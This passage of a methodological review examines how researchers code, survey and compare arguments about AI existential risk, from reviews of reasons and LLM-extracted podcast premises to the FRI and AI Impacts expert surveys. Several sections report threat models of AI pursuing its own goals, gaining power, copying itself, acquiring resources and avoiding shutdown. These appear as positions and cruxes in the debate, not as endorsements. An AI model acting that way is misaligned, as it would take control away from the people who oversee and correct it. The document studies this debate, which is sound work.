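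An abstract has little room for definitions, and the climate study shows how much a full paper can add. But Dönmez and Falenska also read many of the papers themselves, including all those about values, morals and cultural norms, and still found that authors often didn't say which values or norms they meant, or whose. In a group of 75 papers on optimising systems for human preferences, researchers generally used people's ratings of answers as a stand-in for values, without examining the values behind the ratings.

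Two papers could both receive the label "endorses" for a code like "alignment with human values", even if one uses the phrase for the preferences of paid raters and the other for the moral views of a whole society. A codebook for AI safety should therefore have one label for papers that take no position and another for papers whose claim is too vague to code. In the climate study's scheme, both kinds of paper would have counted as "no position". In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scheme, the model had to assign one of four stances to every code it applied, and none of them means "unclear".

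## Reviews that collect arguments instead of papers

A stance code for a whole paper shows that its author contests a claim, but not why. One computer scientist may dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity because she considers superintelligence impossible. Another may expect superintelligence within years but think people will have plenty of chances to correct mistakes. Both papers get the code "contests", although their authors would agree on little else. A reviewer who wants to record such differences has to make the argument the unit of analysis. Bioethics researchers developed a method for this long before anyone applied it to AI.

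### Reviews of reasons

Bioethicists disagree, for example, about whether participants in a drug trial should keep receiving the drug afterwards. *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons* (Sofaer and Strech, 2011) argues that a review should answer the factual question of which reasons people have published for and against continued access, rather than try to settle the debate by weighing up the literature's conclusions. *How to write a systematic review of reasons* (Strech and Sofaer, 2012) sets out the method.

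1. Ask which reasons people have given for or against a view, not whether the view is right.
2. Search for every publication that discusses the view, in all the fields where people discuss it.
3. Mark each passage that gives a reason, and assign it a broad and a narrow type. "Avoiding exploitation" is a broad type, and "avoiding exploiting the countries that host trials" is a narrow one.
4. Record whether the passage uses the reason for or against the view, and whether the author accepts the reason, rejects it or does neither.
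5. Remove repeats within each publication and present all the reasons in an ordered list.

Sofaer and Strech tried this on the question about trial drugs. They found 36 broad and 235 narrow types of reason in 75 publications. No single publication contained more than 59 of the narrow types, and the average informal review contained only 24. Reports by prominent advisory bodies in the United States and Britain had missed whole categories of reasons.

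They also counted how often each reason appeared, and avoiding exploitation came up most, with 96 mentions. But they warn readers not to mistake the most common reasons for the strongest, since an argument may be common only because its supporters publicise it well. They suggest withholding the counts from policymakers if the warning doesn't work. Even a reason that appears only once gets its own line in the list, whereas a percentage from a tally of papers would not show it.

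Others have since used the method on disputes at least as heated as the one over AI, as in *Conscientious objection to participation in abortion by midwives and nurses* and *Gender-Affirming Surgery as a Treatment Option for Gender Dysphoria in Adults*.

The method still relies on reading each passage correctly. In *Did we describe what you meant?*, Mertz, Sofaer and Strech (2014) sent questionnaires about 64 of the 75 publications to their authors, asking whether the codes were right. Only 13 came back complete, covering 98 passages. The authors accepted every code for 77 of these passages (79%). Mertz, who had taken no part in the original coding, checked the other 21 and agreed that 14 contained a mistake. In 3 of the 14, the coders had put the reason under the wrong type. In the other 11, they had misjudged which side the reason supported or whether the author endorsed it. A reviewer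 of AI risk should expect the same pattern, because it is much easier to tell that a passage is about shutting down an AI system than what the author concludes from it.

### Can reviewers grade the arguments?

A list of 235 reasons includes bad ones, and readers would like to know which. Laurence McCullough and colleagues had proposed a grading method in which the reviewer scores each publication 0 or 1 on five points, including the quality of its argument. The reviewer then uses the total to decide how much weight the publication's conclusion deserves.

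Sofaer and Strech reject grading an argument with a single digit, because the digit has to cover both whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are true. It is unclear what score to give a logically valid argument with a false premise, and often nobody knows yet whether a premise is true. This objection is particularly strong for AI risk. Many arguments there depend on whether a highly capable system would resist being switched off, and a reviewer who graded them would mostly be grading how far their authors share the reviewer's expectations.

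Birchley and Ives (2022), in *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful*, agree that reviewers cannot grade arguments neutrally, since people look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. They add that a bad argument can be worth including, because a straw man or a one-sided account may be an important part of a debate. But they think Sofaer and Strech's approach still requires reviewers to judge arguments, because someone has to decide which reasons are similar enough to share a type. They cite an experiment in which people classified behaviour that led to the death of a foetus as "killing" or "letting die" based on their existing moral beliefs.

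The objection applies to AI. A reviewer might group "terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen" with "AI could pursue goals of its own" under the heading "AI could cause extinction". A sceptic who answers only the second argument would seem to have answered both. Birchley and Ives conclude that reviewers should evaluate arguments openly, stop calling the result a systematic review, and let policymakers consult several such reviews. That is reasonable advice for a reviewer who wants to recommend something, but a list of reasons is still more useful than a verdict for showing where people disagree, as long as it includes the original passages so that others can regroup them.

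Researchers can also collect the reasons first and then argue for a position. In *Incorporating Ethically Relevant Empirical Data From Systematic Review of Reasons*, Torrance, Yoon and colleagues used material from a review of reasons about sudden death in epilepsy to argue for a recommendation of their own.

### Splitting podcast arguments into premises

Sofaer and Strech found their review extremely time-consuming and hoped that parts of the work could be automated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does something similar for AI risk, using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, said about AI. The figures below come from the September 2026 revision of the paper, which was first posted in December 2025.

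The material is 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised each guest's views on AI. They then extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from these summaries, along with the stated and unstated premises behind each one. They also labelled conclusions as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

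Next, the models compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they searched for the premises that contradicted each other. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two guests resolved another disagreement.

One such pair consists of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. The models found seven contradictions between them, of which three were roots:

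- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones
- whether countermeasures will emerge, as they did for earlier technologies, when there may be no second chance

The other four, including whether a better AI system is automatically a safer one, depended on the first.

Koçak and colleagues distinguish five types of premise. The table shows how common each type was in the arguments about existential risk, and how often it was at the root of a disagreement. The definitional figures are 100% minus the sum of the other four.

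| Type | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
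| Definitional | Permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Nearly four times as many disagreements come from causal premises as from evaluative ones. Moral disagreements must be rarer still, because the evaluative type also includes judgements about evidence, such as Andreessen's. The guests mention many facts but seldom contradict each other about them.

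In the debate about jobs, forecasts account for 47.8% of the roots and evaluative premises for only 6.7%. Values seem more important in the debate about AI companions and human relationships, where evaluative premises make up about a third of the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues emphasise this contrast in their abstract. But that debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and although evaluative disagreements are more common than the premises would lead one to expect, the difference could easily be due to chance.

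### What the checks covered

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then judged what the models had extracted from the same texts. In the first round, on output from November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they reported that the models had missed others. After revisions, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

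This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary. But the students did not work from the transcripts, so they would not have noticed if a summary distorted what a guest said. The second round also reused the 30 summaries from the first, so it does not show how well the improved procedure works on new ones.

The students also checked only the extraction. The main finding depends on later steps, in which the models decided which premises contradict each other and what type of disagreement each contradiction represents. The only figures for those steps are on how often the models agreed. In the existential risk debate, DeepSeek and Claude found the same contradiction in 74% of cases, and in 60% they also traced it to exactly the same premises. When they found the same contradiction, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. These rates are respectable, but the models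 could agree because they misread the text in the same way.

The borders between the types are also unclear. Two of the three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy involve Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The models classed one as causal and the other as factual, although both are about whether people could recover from a failure. A different coder might therefore get quite different shares of causal and factual disagreements. Few coders would call either disagreement moral, so the contrast between causal and moral disagreements is more reliable.

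### How far one podcast can support the finding

The podcast's host chooses the guests, and he prefers scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. Koçak and colleagues attribute the large number of factual and causal premises to the show's focus on science and technology. Interviews with trade unionists, clergy or civil rights lawyers might well have produced more moral premises, and more disagreement about them.

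The guests also do not count equally. Each pessimistic conclusion about existential risk is compared with up to 87 optimistic ones, so a guest with ten such conclusions could appear in 870 of the roughly 9,200 pairs. Koçak and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of conclusions. This accounts for each conclusion appearing in many pairs, but it treats ten conclusions by one guest as if they came from ten people. Sampling guests instead would give wider margins, though probably not wide enough to close the gap between 40% and 11%.

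Another difficulty is that the episodes span eight years. In the debate about jobs, the models compared Ray Dalio, an investor (episode 54), with Sam Altman of OpenAI (episode 367). Some of their disagreement may reflect how much AI had changed between the two interviews.

The most serious problem is that the procedure filters out one kind of moral disagreement. Two conclusions count as contradictory only if one person could not hold both, and the instructions exclude differences of emphasis. But the coding of papers on AI safety and AI ethics showed that much of the dispute between those fields is about which risks should come first. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, said on the podcast that talk of aligning superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models paired this with the economist Paul Krugman's conclusion that current automation is no worse a threat than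 earlier shifts. They found no contradictory premises, because Krugman was arguing about the scale of job losses and Ng about what deserves attention. Ng's view is partly a judgement about values, which this comparison did not record.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that guests leave their values unstated. They reply that the models recovered unstated premises, which make up 42.5% of the evaluative premises in their data. This partly answers the objection, but the models missed some. For example, Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but neither man's list of premises includes it. Even if they share this value, they might not accept the same risk of extinction for the same benefits. As further support, Koçak and colleagues cite a months-long structured debate between experts, whose organisers also traced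 the disagreement to forecasts and causal models.

The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that when guests on this podcast contradict each other about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, they mostly differ about what will happen and why. It does not show that people who disagree about AI policy mostly share the same values.

A smaller result may be more useful to other reviewers. Pairs of claims labelled optimistic and pessimistic contradicted each other 82% of the time on existential risk, but only 26% of the time on human relationships. In the other pairs on human relationships, one person could have held both views, so opposite labels are weak evidence of disagreement until someone has compared the claims themselves.

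### Sceptics in newspapers and blogs

Ng's complaint is a version of the best-known argument against worrying about existential risk, and it would have been hard to find by searching journals. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that the case for existential risk appears in books, academic papers and the media, while the case against it appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media posts. They found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptical position rigorously, though they mention a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They therefore took three arguments from popular media and rewrote them as premises and conclusions.

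- **The Distraction Argument:** talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now.
- **The Argument from Human Frailty:** the danger comes from human failings, such as misuse and carelessness, and not from AI itself.
- **The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:** people would have many opportunities to step in before an AI system could become a threat to humanity.

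Swoboda and colleagues rewrite the Distraction Argument as premises, so a reader can assess each part separately. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and they add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems.

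Coding everyone who uses this argument as "contests existential risk" would misclassify anyone who thinks the danger is real but overemphasised.

A reviewer could start a codebook with the three arguments, but they are poor evidence of who believes what. Swoboda and colleagues say they chose the arguments they believe to be the most popular, and they do not attribute the full reconstructions to any particular critic. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so a reviewer could usefully ask the critics whether they recognise their own arguments.

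Bareis and colleagues had remarked that critics seem to publish outside the journals they searched. Swoboda and colleagues show that such a search can miss whole lines of argument, not just more papers making familiar points. Their own paper narrows this gap only a little, because a reviewer who searches academic databases today can find the Distraction Argument, but in the words of philosophers who dispute parts of it. A review of reasons can correct the gap with less work than a count of papers can, because one clear newspaper article is enough to put an argument on the list, and the reviewer does not need to know how many similar articles exist.

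People who worry about existential risk have also set out their case informally. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by a research group that studies the future of AI, splits most of its ten arguments into numbered premises and adds counterarguments. One argument has these four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. They won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare.
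3. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI will therefore control most of the future, to humanity's cost.

A coder can use such a list to record which step a sceptic rejects. LeCun would object to the second step, since he expects engineers to build AI that obeys people. Someone who thinks power depends on more than competence would object to the third. The list has the weakness that Birchley and Ives describe, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its arguments overlap and that other people might divide them differently. For eight of the ten arguments, AI Impacts also names people who have discussed the argument favourably, and it estimates an 80% chance that each person endorsed the argument at the time. Few reviewers estimate how reliable their attributions are.

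### A position that fits neither camp

Some writers accept premises from both sides. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and explained its outlook in a November blog post, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their position contains at least seven premises, and a coding scheme with two camps would assign some of them to each camp.

| Premise | Type | Camp it suggests |
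|---|---|---|
| AI is a transformative technology, and its capabilities will keep improving quickly | Forecast | Worried |
| The speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will | Causal | Sceptical |
| The possibility that AI will automate AI research deserves serious study | Evaluative | Worried |
| AI does much worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers, and the gap is growing | Factual | Sceptical |
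| Highly capable models will remain widely available | Forecast | Either |
| Alignment is only one of the defences society needs, and resilience is the most neglected | Evaluative | Either |
| Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform | Evaluative | Neither |

A coder would group the authors with the people who fear advanced AI if the question were whether they take it seriously, but with the sceptics if the question were whether they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Two of them wrote an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), whose title suggests the sceptical camp, but the essay also counts electricity and the internet as "normal".

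Adding a middle category would not help much. It would suggest that the authors hold weaker versions of both views, when they hold some premises of each quite firmly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly to superintelligence. The neutral label in Koçak's study has another drawback, because the study leaves out neutral conclusions when it compares optimists with pessimists.

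Sorting the debate into two camps would also hide an agreement between opponents. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics assume that superintelligence would overcome any social obstacle, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues reject that assumption. A coder who recorded only whether each group favours faster development would miss that the two groups share it.

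Separate premises are also easier to update. Kapoor and colleagues support their claim about open-ended tasks with a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. If the agents' papers start to pass, someone updating the review would have to revisit that premise but could leave the one about slow-moving organisations as it is.

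The essay's four main theses do not mention extinction, so a coder should record no position on that claim instead of guessing one from the rest. A coder should also take the opposing side's premises from that side's own writing, because the essay describes its opponents in terms few of them would use for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues call one opposing view "technological determinism" and say another treats existing institutions as fixed.

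## Surveys and structured debates among experts

Koçak's podcast guests, like the writers in the other corpora, had chosen to talk about AI in public. Most AI researchers never publish anything about its risks, so a review of texts misses any views they hold. Surveys can ask them directly. Respondents may also give opinions anonymously that they would not publish under their own names.

### Eight weeks of argument

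In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in general. The AI experts rated extinction from AI as much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

FRI followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it read, made forecasts and argued online and by video.

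| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
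| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so these medians do not show how common either view is. FRI found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, which includes many people worried about AI. The groups therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as in opinion. Part of the gap may come from how superforecasters approach any question about the distant future.

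The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% was not necessarily a concession, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg's team tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. The team found moderate evidence against this, since participants had each put in 25 to 100 hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

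Another explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. In one example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a certain event will happen. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%:

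0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates has to equal the current estimate, because someone who expects to end up lower should lower the estimate now. A question is a better crux the further its two possible answers would move the estimate.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement therefore does not depend on the pre-2030 events that participants considered. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and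 demonstrations of AI seeking power.

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the groups have different long-term expectations. Both groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of severe harm within 1,000 years were closer together (30% and 40%). However, that question also counted outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, so it is unclear whether the longer period or the broader list of outcomes narrowed the gap.

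The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The evidence for this explanation comes from what participants wrote and said, so it is harder to weigh than the forecasts, but a difference in worldview would explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little.

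A reviewer who coded the sceptics' views as "contests existential risk" would miss that they contested the size of the risk without dismissing it. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many considered their own low estimates worryingly high.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that sceptics may not know AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements and said how well they knew several terms.

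Field found that experts' beliefs tended to form two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

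These clusters group statements, not people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many respondents could hold mixed views. For example, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But in the results, 21% is the share who knew the term fairly well or well, and at least 37% knew a little about it. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Part of it could come from safety researchers, who know the vocabulary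 because of their work and also worry more. Only about eight of them seem to have answered the question about their job, but the sample is small enough for eight people to affect the correlation.

Even a strong correlation would not show that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of which warned about technological dangers, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the 11 sceptics in FRI's project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their final estimate was 0.12%. Some researchers may well become more worried once they know the arguments, but others can know them and still reject them, as these sceptics did.

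### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figure for what AI researchers think about extinction comes from AI Impacts, the group behind the list of ten arguments. It surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the last two surveys. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results, so its newest published figures are three years old and describe opinion in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

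In 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two leading conferences to take a survey, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each 2023 respondent received one of three questions about extinction.

| Risk that respondents estimated | Median | Share above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
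| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate for the risk of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first risk cannot be larger than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how rough these estimates are.

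Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues report these effects and conclude that even the combined answers to a single question are not an accurate guide.

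The questions cover more than extinction, so headlines about a "5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity overstate what respondents said. AI Impacts included severe disempowerment, while FRI's definition of existential catastrophe required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. If AI took power permanently but left a large population and economy in place, only AI Impacts would count that outcome.

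### Criticism and reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. A question about the long-run effects of such machines does include this assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their median answers were similar or higher.

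Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in the survey because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This objection is harder to answer, because two people may both have written 5% with one thinking of a rogue AI and the other of an engineered virus, and they would disagree about what to do.

Others pointed to money from funders associated with effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, said she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She also says that much of the money goes to respondents, whom AI Impacts pays to reduce bias.

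The survey could still exaggerate concern if worried researchers were keener to answer. The size of the error depends on how much keener they were:

true share = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

Here s is the share of respondents who are worried, and r is a worried researcher's probability of responding divided by an unworried researcher's. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the true share would be 25% for r = 2 and 18% for r = 3. A commenter in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation described the survey as being about AI progress.

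Enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the result, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This AI Impacts finding is better evidence than the invitation, but it does not show how many people declined to take part for Dietterich's reasons. AI Impacts later asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two of them listed worries about the consequences of such research among their reasons.

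### Asking what worries researchers most

A newer paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), appears to contradict AI Impacts. In June and July 2024, O’Donovan's team surveyed researchers with AI papers on arXiv, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team present this as a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers.

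The question has the advantage of not suggesting an answer. But someone can worry most about jobs and still see a 5% chance of extinction. The 3% measures priorities rather than probability, so it and the 5% could both be true of the same people. The two surveys also agree on a good deal. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information, more than for any other scenario.

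The 3% also depends on the coding. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate codes for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk (3.4%), these add up to 10.4%, about the same as the largest category, malicious use (10.6%). The true total may be lower, because an answer could receive up to three codes, and not everyone who worries about alignment fears extinction. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders.

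Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts who can predict the future, and that its probability questions exclude other ways of seeing the risks. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's newer survey had a much lower response rate. O'Donovan's team report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed responses from 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

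### Who counts as an expert

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the two conferences that later supplied Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers. O'Donovan's team included social scientists if they had posted AI papers on arXiv. Field accepted people with a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning. FRI gave most of the places in its sceptical group to experts in forecasting.

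The choice can change the answer by a factor of more than ten. The first three rows of the table come from FRI's 2022 tournament, as Grace and colleagues report it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is the source for the last row, in which an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from AI Impacts.

| Who answered | Risk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
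| AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| People attending a Harvard event on the subject | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, and answered more than two years after the AI authors did. Experts on existential risk are also self-selected, because someone who considers such risks negligible is unlikely to make a career of studying them. But people who have never studied the question may have little basis for an answer. A survey should therefore report each group separately, as the tournament did, rather than combine them into a single "expert view".

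### Newer panels and their thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, with members of the public for comparison (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, FRI asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Respondents gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

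| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous fast progress would be. Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly can still estimate the danger if it did. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

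The forecasts depend heavily on how much harm the question specifies. FRI also asked for the probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, so the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group on this question.

A second panel used the word "catastrophic" much more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, these outcomes included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. FRI's definition requires roughly 800 times as many deaths, and $100 billion in damage is enough only for its lesser "harm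 event". If a reviewer put both panels' estimates in one table under "risk of catastrophe", the panels would appear to disagree, but the difference might come only from their definitions.

### When a number does not fit the view

People who are not used to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When FRI showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

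Grace doubts that this explains the AI researchers' answers. Someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many researchers gave 10% or more. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons, but AI Impacts does not report having tested the explanation directly by giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

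The criticism of FRI's panel concerned a different wording problem. FRI had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each of several scenarios, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ widely, because an expert who is 90% sure of slow progress might expect nearly the whole panel to choose that scenario, or might expect many colleagues to choose another. FRI corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

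No choice of scale helps someone who thinks the question makes no sense. A researcher who considers "superintelligence" a confused idea can enter 0%, skip the question or refuse the survey, as Dietterich did for related reasons. A 0% looks like a confident forecast, and a refusal is lost among the 85% who did not respond. Surveys could offer an option such as "I reject a premise of this question", with space to name it. The optional comments in Field's survey show what people might write there. For example, one respondent insisted that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

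### Interviews that a language model coded

In an interview, people can dispute a question and explain their answer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, faster each time, until they no longer need people. Of the 25 researchers, 23 were comfortable discussing the idea, or at least speculating about it. The other two disliked the term itself, an objection that a questionnaire without room for comments would have missed.

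Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That share is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because of how the participants were recruited. Field's team invited 182 people, found seven of the participants by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. However, the team also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

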